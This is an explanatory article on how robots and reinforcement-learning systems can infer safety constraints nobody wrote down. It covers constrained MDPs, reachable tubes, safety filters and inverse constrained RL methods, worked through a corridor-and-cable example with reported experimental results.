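# Learning safety constraints that are not specified in advance

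## Safety constraints and what it means not to know them

A safety constraint is a rule about which states a robot or other automated system must avoid, or which actions it must not take. For example, a delivery robot must not run into people, and a surgical arm must not push harder than tissue can bear. Two fields of engineering deal with such rules. Safe control starts from a mathematical model of how a machine moves and looks for controllers that provably keep it within the rules. Safe reinforcement learning lets a machine improve by trial and error while trying to keep it within the rules.

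Both fields usually assume that somebody has already written the rule in a form that a computer can evaluate. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, note that researchers have paid far less attention to specifying constraints than to enforcing them. When there is no written rule, the system has to infer one from people's demonstrations of the task, their interventions to stop or correct the robot, or their language.

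### Policies, rewards and costs

The *state* is what one needs to know about the system at a given moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. An *action* is something the system can do next, such as braking or turning the wheel. A *policy*, written π, picks an action in each state, sometimes partly by chance, and a *reward* r scores each state and action by how well the task is going. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, perhaps with some chance involved, the setup is a Markov decision process. J(π, r) is the total reward that policy π collects over a run, averaged over chance, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes this total.

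A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second score, the cost c. In the simplest case c is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 everywhere else. The problem then reads:

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ d

where d is a budget for the total cost. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, solve problems of this form in a common way, by running ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined reward r − λc. If the resulting policy overspends the budget, the algorithm raises the weight λ and trains again; if the policy underspends, the weight comes down. Nobody has to guess in advance how many points of reward a collision is worth.

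The budget d limits the average cost J(π, c), not the cost of each run. Suppose d is 0.1 and each step in a forbidden state costs 1. A policy that spends a single step in a forbidden state in one run out of ten has an average cost of 0.1. So does a policy that spends ten steps in forbidden states in one run out of a hundred and none in the other 99. Both satisfy the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a soft constraint, because it tolerates even a very costly state if the policy is unlikely enough to reach it.

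A *hard* constraint must never be violated. If costs cannot be negative, setting d to zero makes the constraint hard, since an average of non-negative numbers is zero only when practically all of them are zero. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, ranging from a limit on expected cumulative cost to a threshold that the system must respect at every step with probability one. The survey also shows that the chance of entering a forbidden state during a run is no greater than the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states. This holds because any run that enters one spends at least one step there. A budget of 0.1 expected steps therefore caps the chance of a violation at 10%.

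The reverse does not hold. The policy with one terrible run in a hundred has only a 1% probability of violating the rule, but it would fail a budget of 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a cost function for which a limit on cumulative cost implies a chosen limit on the probability of unsafe states, and notes in its appendix that the converse does not hold.

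A limit on expected cost is often not enough for a robot near people because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, it cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe. Hard limits at every step, however, make learning much more difficult, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), and engineers often enforce them with a separate mechanism outside the learned policy.

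### When harm has happened and when it can no longer be avoided

A car is driving along a narrow track towards a tree, with no room to swerve. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which here are all the states in which the car is touching the tree. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second each second, it needs 25 metres to stop. When it is 15 metres from the tree, it is not yet in the failure set, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

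That state lies in the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which no way of controlling this particular car is guaranteed to avoid the failure set. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction between the tube and the failure set with a car in a forest. Formally, a state is safe if some way of controlling the car keeps it out of the failure set forever, despite any disturbances, such as wind or friction, within assumed bounds. The tube consists of all the other states. It includes the failure set, since a car that starts out against the tree has failed at time zero.

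Unlike the failure set, the tube also depends on the vehicle's speed and braking. At 10 metres per second the car needs only 6.25 metres to stop. On a wet track that halves the braking, the faster car needs 50, so the tube doubles in length even though the tree has not moved. Keeping a machine safe therefore requires looking beyond the present moment. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) centre their account of safety on the point that satisfying a constraint now does not ensure that the system can satisfy it later. Engineers can compute the tube from a failure set and a model of the dynamics, but the computation required by the usual grid method grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so they approximate the tube for complicated robots.

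### The safety filter and what it takes for granted

A *safety filter* checks each proposed action against a constraint before the machine carries it out. It lets the action through if the constraint allows it and otherwise substitutes another. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes this as a common remedy for planners and learned policies that offer no formal guarantee. In the least restrictive version, which Borquez (2026) sets out in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, the ordinary controller acts without interference until the state reaches the edge of the backward reachable tube. The filter then substitutes the action that best steers the state away from the tube. Other filters choose the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the constraint.

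A recent trial shows how well this can work and how much a person supplies beforehand. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, put a filter on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, while an operator moved its arms through a virtual-reality headset. The robot had to work one of two neighbouring wall switches without touching the other. The filter checked the operator's command nominally fifty times a second and changed it only when the tool would otherwise come within 5 centimetres of something off limits. The operator deliberately steered towards the wrong switch in each of twelve rounds, and the robot never touched it. The robot worked the right switch in ten rounds, and the operator attributed the other two failures to the arm's reach. The trial was small, and the switches carried no current.

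People supplied the filter's constraint. Somebody marked the cabinets, handles and walls in the camera image, somebody chose the 5 centimetres, and the operator named the target switch, which the software then removed from the forbidden objects. The filter could not have worked out any of this itself. *Physical AI* lists valid constraints among the conditions for a separate checker to be effective, and a proof that a filter never lets the system break its constraint applies only to the constraint the filter was given.

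### Why nobody has written the constraint down

Sometimes people know what they want to avoid but cannot specify exactly which situations count. Qadri and colleagues give the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. This rule is easy to state in English but hard to write as a function that takes in sensor readings and returns "allowed" or "forbidden", because the same slope may be harmless when the vehicle drives straight uphill at walking pace and dangerous when it drives sideways at speed with a load on the roof. Similarly, Xie and colleagues note that a robot carrying food through a crowded restaurant needs limits that involve its speed, the distribution of weight on the tray and its contact with its surroundings to keep the tray from spilling.

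The diners in the restaurant also disagree about how close the robot should come. One is comfortable when it comes within a foot or two to hand over a plate, while another wants it to keep its distance. No measurement will settle which of them is right. Xie and colleagues allow for some of this variation by treating what a user wants as a set of acceptable constraints, within which the user's wishes may shift from moment to moment. This seems sensible, and it is a useful reminder that there isn't always one exact constraint for the robot to learn.

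What counts as safe also depends on context. In their survey, Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a motorway, where the proper gap is smaller in slow, dense traffic and good weather and larger when cars are fast and the road is wet. They add that some constraints are known only from an expert's own experience. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, observe that a robot should move an empty cup and a full one differently near electronics. A programmer could write rules for cups, sponges and spray cans, but there is no obvious end to the rules a household robot would need.

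People also leave much of what they want unsaid. Kim and colleagues imagine asking a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You would not think to tell the friend not to break your plates, because any human helper already knows that. For the same reason, the owner of a kitchen robot is likely to forget to tell the robot.

In all these cases a rule exists in some sense. The *true constraint* is the rule the responsible people would endorse about which states or actions are forbidden, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *learned constraint* is a system's estimate of that rule, inferred from human data.

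### Two ways of being wrong

The learned constraint can differ from the true one in two directions. A *falsely permitted region* contains states that the learned constraint allows and the true constraint forbids. Entering this region causes the harm that the true constraint is meant to prevent, and a safety filter offers no protection there because it treats those states as safe. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped round the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot keeps its arm clear of the pitcher, as its rule requires, but when it pulls the lamp away, the cord drags the pitcher off the table.

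That story is hypothetical, but Liu and colleagues measured the same error in their humanoid study, in a simulated task with a push-button. They compared a constraint that let only the tip of the index finger touch the button with a coarser one that let any part of the robot touch any part of the target, including the guard around it. Under the coarser constraint, the robot pressed the button in all nine runs, but in three of them it made contact that the constraint allowed and the experimenters had meant to rule out. Under the finer constraint, it made nine presses without any such contact.

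A *falsely forbidden region* is the opposite, a set of states that the learned constraint rules out but the true constraint allows. These errors usually make the robot less useful, because it takes detours or gives up on tasks that it could have done safely. Kim and colleagues warn that methods for learning constraints from demonstrations tend to forbid everything the expert did not happen to do, which transfers poorly to new tasks. The errors can also go unnoticed, since a robot that never enters a region gets no evidence that it is harmless. Occasionally they reduce safety too, when the only way out of a dangerous situation leads through a state that the learned constraint forbids.

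Caution alone is not enough, because a robot that forbids itself everything avoids permitting anything unsafe but also never delivers a plate. A learned constraint can also make both kinds of error, permitting unsafe behavior in some regions and forbidding safe behavior in others.

### A cable in a corridor

A small example illustrates these ideas. A robot has to get from a start to a goal through one of two corridors, which meet only at the two ends. The short corridor passes through cells A, B and C, in that order, and takes 4 steps. The other takes 6. Each step reduces the robot's reward by one point. A cable lies on B, and the robot must not drive over it. The robot has a correct map of both corridors but does not know about the cable.

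The true constraint is "never enter B", and the failure set is B alone. If the robot can stop and turn round in every cell, the backward reachable tube is also just B. If the robot has enough momentum that it always rolls one more cell before it can stop, the tube is larger, because a robot that enters A from the start cannot avoid hitting the cable, even though A itself is free.

With no constraint, the best policy takes the short corridor and crosses the cable on every run. With the true constraint as a hard limit, the best policy takes the long corridor, which adds 2 steps. Under a cumulative limit that allows an average of 0.1 entries into B per run, the best policy chooses at random, taking the short corridor in one run out of ten and the long one otherwise. It averages 5.8 steps and satisfies the limit exactly, but still damages the cable about once in ten runs.

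Errors in a hard learned constraint play out as follows:

| Cells the learned constraint forbids | Route to the goal | Steps | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short corridor | 4 | B is falsely permitted; the robot drives over the cable |
| B | Long corridor | 6 | No error |
| A and B | Long corridor | 6 | A is falsely forbidden; no loss on this trip, but the robot will refuse to fetch a parcel from A |
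| B and one cell of the long corridor | None | – | One cell is falsely forbidden; the robot cannot do the task |

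## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person, or of a policy that already knows the rules, doing a task while respecting the true constraint. Suppose someone who knows about the cable steers the robot from the start to the goal three times and takes the long corridor each time, even though the robot's map shows that the short corridor would save two steps. The driver gave up reward by taking the longer route, so something in the short corridor was probably off limits.

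The methods below all rest on this inference, which only works under certain conditions. The learner needs the reward to determine that the short corridor was the better route. It also needs a way to predict how the robot moves, to confirm that the driver could have taken the short corridor. Finally, the driver must have been trying to do the task well. If the driver chose the long corridor for the view, the robot would wrongly learn to avoid the short one.

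### Routes too cheap to be allowed

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turn the inference into an algorithm. They score a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions in one run, by what it costs the robot in distance or effort, so a low cost here means a high reward. If the demonstration is the cheapest trajectory that satisfies every constraint, then any cheaper trajectory must break at least one. The learner therefore looks for trajectories that

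- cost less than the demonstration, and
- obey every constraint it already knows: the robot's dynamics, the limits on its controls, and the start and goal.

Since these trajectories break none of the known constraints, they must break the unknown one.

On a small grid, a computer can list all the lower-cost trajectories. For continuous motion there are infinitely many, so Chou and colleagues sample them with a procedure called hit-and-run. It starts from one trajectory in the set, deforms it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it in the set, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the samples spread evenly over the set.

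Each sample is a weak clue, because it shows that at least one state along the way is forbidden but doesn't show which. To combine the clues, Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell z an unknown O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. An integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, then looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

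the sum of O(z) over the cells that a demonstration visits = 0

the sum of O(z) over the cells that a cheaper trajectory visits ≥ 1

In the corridor example, every cell of the long corridor gets a 0, and O(A) + O(B) + O(C) must be at least 1. Seven of the eight ways of labelling A, B and C meet this condition. The right one is among them, but the demonstrations fit the other six equally well.

The constraint is much easier to locate when a trajectory that scores better on the task objective differs from the demonstration in only a few places. If it differs at a single point, the new point must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstration fixed and sample replacements for short segments.

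An example on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region shows how much the learner gains from also using trajectories with lower cost than the demonstrations. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, about 34 million. Four demonstrations cut this to 256 if the learner uses only the fact that the visited cells are safe. If it also uses the lower-cost trajectories, 3 remain, and no further task on that grid could distinguish them.

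The integer program can also identify cells that are certainly forbidden by marking one cell as allowed and checking whether any solution remains. If none does, that cell must be forbidden. In the corridor, no single cell can be proved forbidden this way. An engineer who wants one definite answer can add a preference for, say, smooth shapes. With such a preference, Chou and colleagues recovered a U-shaped region without error for a simple moving point. However, the answer is no longer certain, because it depends on the preference being right.

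### The constraint that makes the demonstrations likely

Instead of treating all consistent constraints alike, Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how well they predict the demonstrations. They assume that the expert usually does well but not perfectly, so that a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) has probability

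P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z

if the constraint allows it and zero otherwise. Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all allowed trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β describes how careful the expert is. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert comes closer to always choosing the best trajectory.

Take β = 1 and suppose that the robot always goes straight through one corridor or the other. With a reward of −1 per step, the short route earns −4 and the long one −6. If nothing is forbidden, the probability of the long route is

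e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.12

so three independent demonstrations of it have a likelihood of about 0.0017. If the short corridor is closed, only the long route remains and the likelihood is 1. The demonstrations are about 590 times more likely with the closure than without it.

That factor depends heavily on β. If the learner assumes a much sloppier driver, with β = 0.1, the long route has a probability of 0.45 even without a constraint, and the same three demonstrations favor the closure by a factor of only 11.

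Since the rewards and the demonstrations are fixed, a constraint can raise the likelihood only by making Z smaller. The best constraint therefore rules out the trajectories with the greatest total probability while still allowing every demonstration. Without further limits, it would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only constraints that forbid a single state, action or feature (a property that several states or actions share), and adding them one at a time.

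Their algorithm first predicts how often an expert who knew only the constraints found so far would visit each state, take each action or meet each feature. It discards every candidate constraint that a demonstration violates and adds the remaining one with the highest predicted frequency. It repeats these steps until another constraint would barely reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the distributions of predicted and demonstrated trajectories differ.

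In the corridor example, this divergence is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, before the algorithm adds any constraints. Forbidding any one of cells A, B and C reduces it to zero, so the algorithm forbids one of them and stops. Because the three cells tie, it would pick the one with the cable only by chance.

Adding constraints one at a time does not always produce the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry show that two constraints chosen this way rule out at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would. The share never falls below about 63%, however many constraints the algorithm adds. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write the same method with an explicit penalty on the size of the constraint set, which also discourages the learner from forbidding too much.

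Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, using 100 demonstrations of a trip from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It identified forbidden states, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which is understandable because someone heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed.

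The other test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor, which Scobee and Sastry divided into one-foot squares. Nobody had written down a reward for walking, so they estimated one from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but avoiding those already made people unlikely to enter the others. It also marked three squares by mistake. With a lower stopping threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle but probably made more such mistakes.

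### Replacing the list of candidates with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's method needs a list of candidate constraints, which is possible for the squares of a floor but not for the positions and speeds of a robot with a dozen joints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) keeps their likelihood but replaces the list with a neural network. The network takes a state and an action and returns a number ζ between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean "allowed" and values near 0 mean "forbidden". A trajectory's score is the product of its steps' scores, so a single forbidden step is enough to rule it out.

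Training alternates between a policy and this network. With the network held fixed, ordinary constrained reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns a high reward at a low expected cost, where the cost is 1 − ζ. A bonus for randomness keeps the policy close to the exp(reward) distribution. Next, the algorithm compares the policy's trajectories with the demonstrations and changes the network's parameters in the direction

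average of ∇log ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇log ζ over the policy's trajectories

This raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the policy goes. Then the algorithm trains the policy again.

The two corridors show why this training converges. At first the network allows everything, and with β = 1 the policy takes the short corridor in 88% of its runs. At each cell of the long corridor, the demonstrations push log ζ up by 1 and the policy pushes it down by 0.12, for a net push of +0.88. At A, B and C, the cells of the short corridor, the net push is −0.88. The pushes cancel at the start and the goal, which every run visits. The network therefore begins to mark the short corridor as forbidden, and the next policy uses it less. Once the policy uses only the long corridor, its average matches that of the demonstrations and the network stops changing. By then it has lowered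 ζ equally at A, B and C.

A network trained on limited data tends to overfit, so Anwar and colleagues add a term that favors forbidding as little as possible. Training a new policy for each network update would be slow, so they also reuse each policy's trajectories for several updates, weighting them to correct for their age.

Anwar and colleagues want a hard constraint but can't train with one, because their network never returns exactly 1. Every trajectory therefore counts as at least a slight violation, and no policy could meet a limit of zero, so they set a very small positive limit.

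### One constraint for many tasks

Kim and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two optimizers, a policy player and a constraint player. Let π_E be the expert's policy and F_c the *hypothesis class*, the set of constraints that the learner is able to represent. The policy player has to solve

minimise over π: J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

subject to: max over c in F_c of [J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)] ≤ 0

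The top line asks for as much reward as possible. The bottom line requires the policy to be at least as safe as the expert under every constraint in the class. There is a second optimization problem inside this requirement, which is why the objective is called bilevel: the constraint player has to find the constraint under which the policy looks worst in comparison with the expert. Combining the two lines with a weight λ, as in an ordinary CMDP, gives the game

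max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

In each round, the constraint player picks a constraint that the policies so far violate much more than the expert does. A stabilizing term keeps this choice from changing too sharply between rounds. The policy player then finds the best policy whose cost under that constraint is no higher than the expert's. In the corridor, the policy player first chooses the short route, the constraint player then puts a cost on A, B and C, and the policy player switches to the long route.

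Kim and colleagues prove that, if the true constraint lies in the hypothesis class, at least one of the constraints the game produces leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's cost under the true constraint exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The expert must be safe but need not be optimal. The theorem does not guarantee that the game recovers the true constraint, and it bounds only the average cost, so a particular run could still violate the constraint.

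The guarantee also covers only the demonstrated task. Kim and colleagues attribute the excessive caution of learned constraints on other tasks to how the policy is trained. Many methods reward a policy for some randomness, so it occasionally visits every state it can reach. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit, whether or not it was dangerous.

Their remedy is to learn from K tasks at once, each with its own reward but all with the same constraint:

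max over c, min over π¹…πᴷ, max over λ¹…λᴷ ≥ 0, of Σₖ [J(π_Eᵏ, rᵏ − λᵏc) − J(πᵏ, rᵏ − λᵏc)]

The constraint player may pick only constraints that the experts satisfy on every task. Suppose the driver in the corridor example also fetches a parcel from A, entering and leaving through the start, and another from C, entering and leaving through the goal. These trips show that A and C are allowed, so only a ban on B can explain why the driver never goes straight through.

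Kim and colleagues tried to infer the walls of a simulated maze from demonstrations of ten tasks with different goals. The four-legged robot in the maze could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Combining the outputs of ten separately trained networks also failed, but a single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls. Kim and colleagues also prove that if tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, learning from enough of them yields a constraint that is, on average, nearly as safe as the expert on new tasks from that distribution.

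Kim and colleagues compare their method, a game played over several rounds, with a version of the one from Chou and colleagues on two simpler problems, a speed limit and a boundary line. After ten rounds, the game had an error of 0.006 on the speed limit and almost none on the line, while the older method had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. Kim and colleagues had to modify the older method because their trajectories had more than a thousand steps, too long for hit-and-run sampling, so they searched for policies with higher reward instead. On the speed limit, the gain came from the later rounds, since the game's error after one round was 0.249, almost the same as the older method's.

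 On that problem the later rounds made nearly all the difference.

### Learning without unsafe data

Anwar and colleagues' method and the game both train policies under unfinished constraints, and both have to run these policies in a simulator or on a real robot. Collisions in a simulator do no harm, but a real robot would drive over the cable many times before learning to avoid it. ICSDICE, which Quan, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids new trials by learning from fixed recordings. However, someone has to collect recordings of worse behavior that may include violations, in addition to the expert's demonstrations.

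In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) propose a method that learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. They call it Counterfactual KKT, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best allowed solution of many optimization problems.

Imagine a driver who takes the shortest route past a bollard while keeping a required distance from it. On the straight stretches, no small change of course would shorten the trip. Beside the bollard, moving a little closer would shorten it, and the driver doesn't do so. The KKT conditions describe this situation with a constraint function c, which is positive in forbidden states, and a number λ for each moment, which measures how strongly the constraint pushes back:

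- c ≤ 0 at every moment, so the driver never breaks the constraint.
- λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0, so the constraint pushes back only where the driver is exactly at its limit.
- The pull of the reward, the push of the constraint and the effect of the vehicle's dynamics balance, so no small change would help.

Here the learner has the trajectory and looks for a c that makes the conditions hold, whereas an engineer normally knows c and looks for the trajectory. Zhang and colleagues represent c with a neural network and train a second network on the demonstrations to predict how the robot moves. Checking the conditions on whole trajectories at once made training numerically unstable, so they check one step at a time, which only approximates the true conditions.

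The conditions apply only along the expert's path and reveal little about states farther away. To learn about those states, the method takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, adds random changes to the expert's actions, and uses the learned model to predict the resulting trajectory, without ever running it on the robot. It then adds up the predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward still available after the last step, and compares this total with the model's prediction for the expert's own actions. If the altered trajectory has the higher total, the method treats it as forbidden and trains c to be positive, on average, along it.

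Lemma 1 in the paper shows that if the expert's trajectory is the best of all allowed trajectories, any imagined rollout that earns more reward than the expert's actions must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise, following the rollout and then continuing in the best allowed way would give an allowed trajectory that is better than the expert's.

The proof requires a globally optimal expert, a perfect model of the dynamics and an exact value for what follows the rollout. Zhang and colleagues don't expect any of these to hold exactly. Global optimality is also a stronger requirement than the KKT conditions, which a locally optimal trajectory can satisfy. For example, a driver who doesn't know about the short corridor might drive the long one so well that no small change would improve the trip. Using the lemma, we would then wrongly conclude that the short corridor violates a constraint.

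Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the imagined rollouts against the true constraint in five simulated tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the rollouts the method kept contained a violation. This is encouraging, but they compared these rollouts with the recordings of worse behavior, not with the rollouts the method discarded, so it is hard to tell how much the reward test contributes. The kept rollouts also included states that were allowed, about a quarter of the total in a task with a hopping robot. Training on the average pushes the network to forbid these states too.

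### How well Counterfactual KKT works

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions (the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one). The overlap averaged 0.707 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE had extra recordings. For every method, they marked as forbidden the 15% of each maze that the method scored as most suspicious. The overlap therefore measures how well a method ranks places by danger, but not whether it can locate the boundary by itself.

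When a planner used the learned constraints to find routes, the robot still entered forbidden areas, but it spent less time there than with ICSDICE. The share of time fell from 17.4% to 4.2% in one maze, from 20.0% to 8.5% in another, from 14.0% to 8.0% in the maze with a round obstacle, and from 20.9% to 9.3% in a zigzag. Some of the remaining violations came from the controller, which cut corners. In the zigzag, the robot still spent 6.0% of the time in forbidden areas with a planner given the true constraint. Around the round obstacle, the robot had no violations with that planner, so the controller does not explain the 8.0% there.

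The harder tests used robots with many joints in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table gives the average number of constraint-violating steps per 1,000-step run. Its last two columns show how much of the recorded worse behavior the true and learned constraints each allow.

| Task and constraint | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT | Reduction | Truly allowed | Allowed by Counterfactual KKT |
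|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% | 77.4% | 68.1% |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% | 63.2% | 52.8% |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% | 45.3% | 24.1% |
| HalfCheetah, boundary line | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% | 51.2% | 36.0% |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% | 25.9% | 20.3% |

Violations fell in every task, by 34.6% to 96.8%, but a robot that breaks its constraint in 54 or 74 steps out of 1,000 is not safe in any ordinary sense. The results also varied widely between training runs. For the ant with a speed limit, the standard deviation of ICSDICE's violations was larger than their average. Counterfactual KKT learned its constraint without unsafe data, but Zhang and colleagues then used the recordings of worse behavior to train the policies they tested, using the learned constraint to filter out whatever it classed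 as forbidden.

In all five tasks, the learned constraint was stricter overall than the true one, but the robots still broke the true constraint. For the hopper, the network's scores separated allowed from forbidden states only slightly better than chance. This suggests that the network misclassified both allowed and forbidden states, although a policy can also break a constraint that the network has learned correctly.

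Zhang and colleagues also trained the network with each half of the method alone. With only the imagined rollouts, it forbade every recorded transition in all five tasks. With only the KKT conditions, it allowed too much in four of the five. The rollouts help the network identify suspicious states, while the KKT conditions along the expert's path keep it from forbidding everything.

The method also depends on an accurate reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with one learned by a network, violations by the ant with limited joint speeds rose from 15.3 to 89.4 steps per 1,000, slightly more than with ICSDICE. Training the network to match the true reward's slope as well as its value reduced violations only to 67.0 steps per 1,000.

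In a simpler experiment, the learner already knew the form of the constraint and had to find a single number. Zhang and colleagues applied the KKT conditions directly, using an integer program and no imagined rollouts. In the BlockedAnt task, the robot had to stay at positions x ≥ −3.0, whereas the ant in the table had a constraint on its joints. From one demonstration, the integer program estimated the boundary at −2.05, while a version of ICSDICE with additional recordings estimated it at −3.99.

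The two errors are almost equal in size but have opposite effects. A boundary at −2.05 falsely forbids everything between −3.0 and −2.05, so the robot turns back earlier than it needs to. A boundary at −3.99 falsely permits everything between −3.99 and −3.0, so a safety filter would let the robot walk almost a full unit into the forbidden region. ICSDICE can also forbid too much. For HalfCheetah, which had the same true boundary, it put the boundary at −1.23. The integer program put it at −2.98, and it did not permit too much in any of the four tasks on which Zhang and colleagues tried it.

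## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Even with a perfect expert, exact knowledge of the reward and dynamics, and unlimited recordings, the learner may be unable to determine parts of the true constraint. In the corridor example, seven ways of labelling A, B and C fit the drives through the long corridor, and a thousand more recordings of the same drive would not rule out any of them.

The engineer therefore has to supply a rule for choosing among the seven possible forbidden sets. A rule that prefers the smallest set leaves a tie between forbidding only A, only B or only C. The opposite rule, which forbids every cell that could be forbidden, selects all three.

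The choice makes no difference on the original trip, but it matters when somebody asks the robot to sweep the floor at B. A robot that has learned to avoid only A takes the long way round through C and drives onto the cable. A robot that has learned to avoid all three rightly refuses, but it also refuses safe errands to A and C.

The learner could do better if it knew how the driver would behave in places that the recordings never reach. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the expert's full policy, which gives what the expert would do in every state, and work out which moves the learner has to forbid. They compare following this policy from the start with first making one move that the expert never makes and then following the policy. If making the move first would earn more reward, the move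 must carry an extra safety penalty, because otherwise the expert would make it. If it would earn no more, the learner doesn't need to penalize the move.

A driver placed at A and told to reach the goal would turn back and reach it by the long corridor in 7 steps, even though going through B and C would take only 3. The driver rejects the shorter route, so stepping onto B must break the constraint. Stepping from the start into A gains nothing, because the driver would then turn back. The full policy therefore identifies B as the forbidden cell, but recordings that all begin at the start never show what the driver would do at A.

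### Constraints that never got in the way

A constraint shows up in optimal demonstrations only where the expert could have earned more reward by breaking it. For example, if a driver has no reason to go faster than 20 miles an hour, recordings of the driving won't show that the limit is 30. Kim and colleagues point out that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, the learner has no clear way to choose between them.

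They also work out how much data it would take to determine a constraint completely. Each policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each action in each state. The policy's average cost is a weighted sum of the entries, so a limit on that cost forms a flat boundary in the space of these lists, with the allowed policies on one side. Just as two points fix a line in a plane and three fix a plane in ordinary space, fixing this boundary takes as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action. A grid with 100 cells and four possible moves would require 400 experts.

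Each of these experts must be optimal for its own task, and the constraint must prevent each from earning a higher reward, since otherwise the expert does not lie on the boundary. Even with these requirements, the result does not cover a ban such as "never enter B", because it also requires experts to take every available action at least occasionally, and an expert who respects the ban never drives onto B.

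Kim and colleagues conclude that exact recovery is the wrong goal for realistic problems and aim instead for safety on new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the run length and the inverse square of the acceptable error, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, while squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of tasks. This goal is far more manageable than exact recovery, but it offers no protection when a constraint never comes up in the usual tasks. If no household errand goes near the balcony door, a robot can learn from every errand without learning that it must keep the door shut.

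### From one task to many

Learning from a single task tends to make a robot too cautious. One method that Kim and colleagues discuss is deliberately this cautious. It treats all unseen behavior as unsafe and lets the robot choose only among mixtures of the demonstrated trajectories. The method doesn't need the expert's reward, but the robot can do little on a new task except replay old ones.

Varied tasks are the remedy, as the maze experiment showed, but the way the learner combines them matters. Suppose one driver visits A and returns, another visits C and returns, and a third takes the long corridor, and a separate network learns from each. The first network forbids everything except the start and A, the second everything except the goal and C, and the third the whole short corridor. If the robot avoids whatever any network forbids, it has nowhere left to go. If it averages the three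 outputs, with 1 for forbidden and 0 for allowed, B scores 1 and the safe cells A and C score two thirds, so whether it can enter A and C depends on where the engineer puts the threshold. With ten tasks, a safe cell that only one expert crossed would score 0.9, which is hard to tell from a wall. This is probably part of why combining ten separate networks failed in the maze. A single network that learns from all the recordings avoids this problem, because a crossing by any expert counts against forbidding the cell.

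The maze experiment also showed that policies can behave well before the learned constraint is accurate. After one round of the game, the learned policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks, but the walls appeared in the learned constraint only over later rounds. A robot that behaves well on the tasks it learned from may therefore still have an inaccurate model of what is forbidden.

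One task can be enough if the hypothesis class is small. In the speed-limit test, Kim and colleagues restricted the learner to linear functions of the robot's speed, and it recovered the true limit of 0.75 from a single task. They had already supplied much of the answer by specifying that the constraint depended only on speed.

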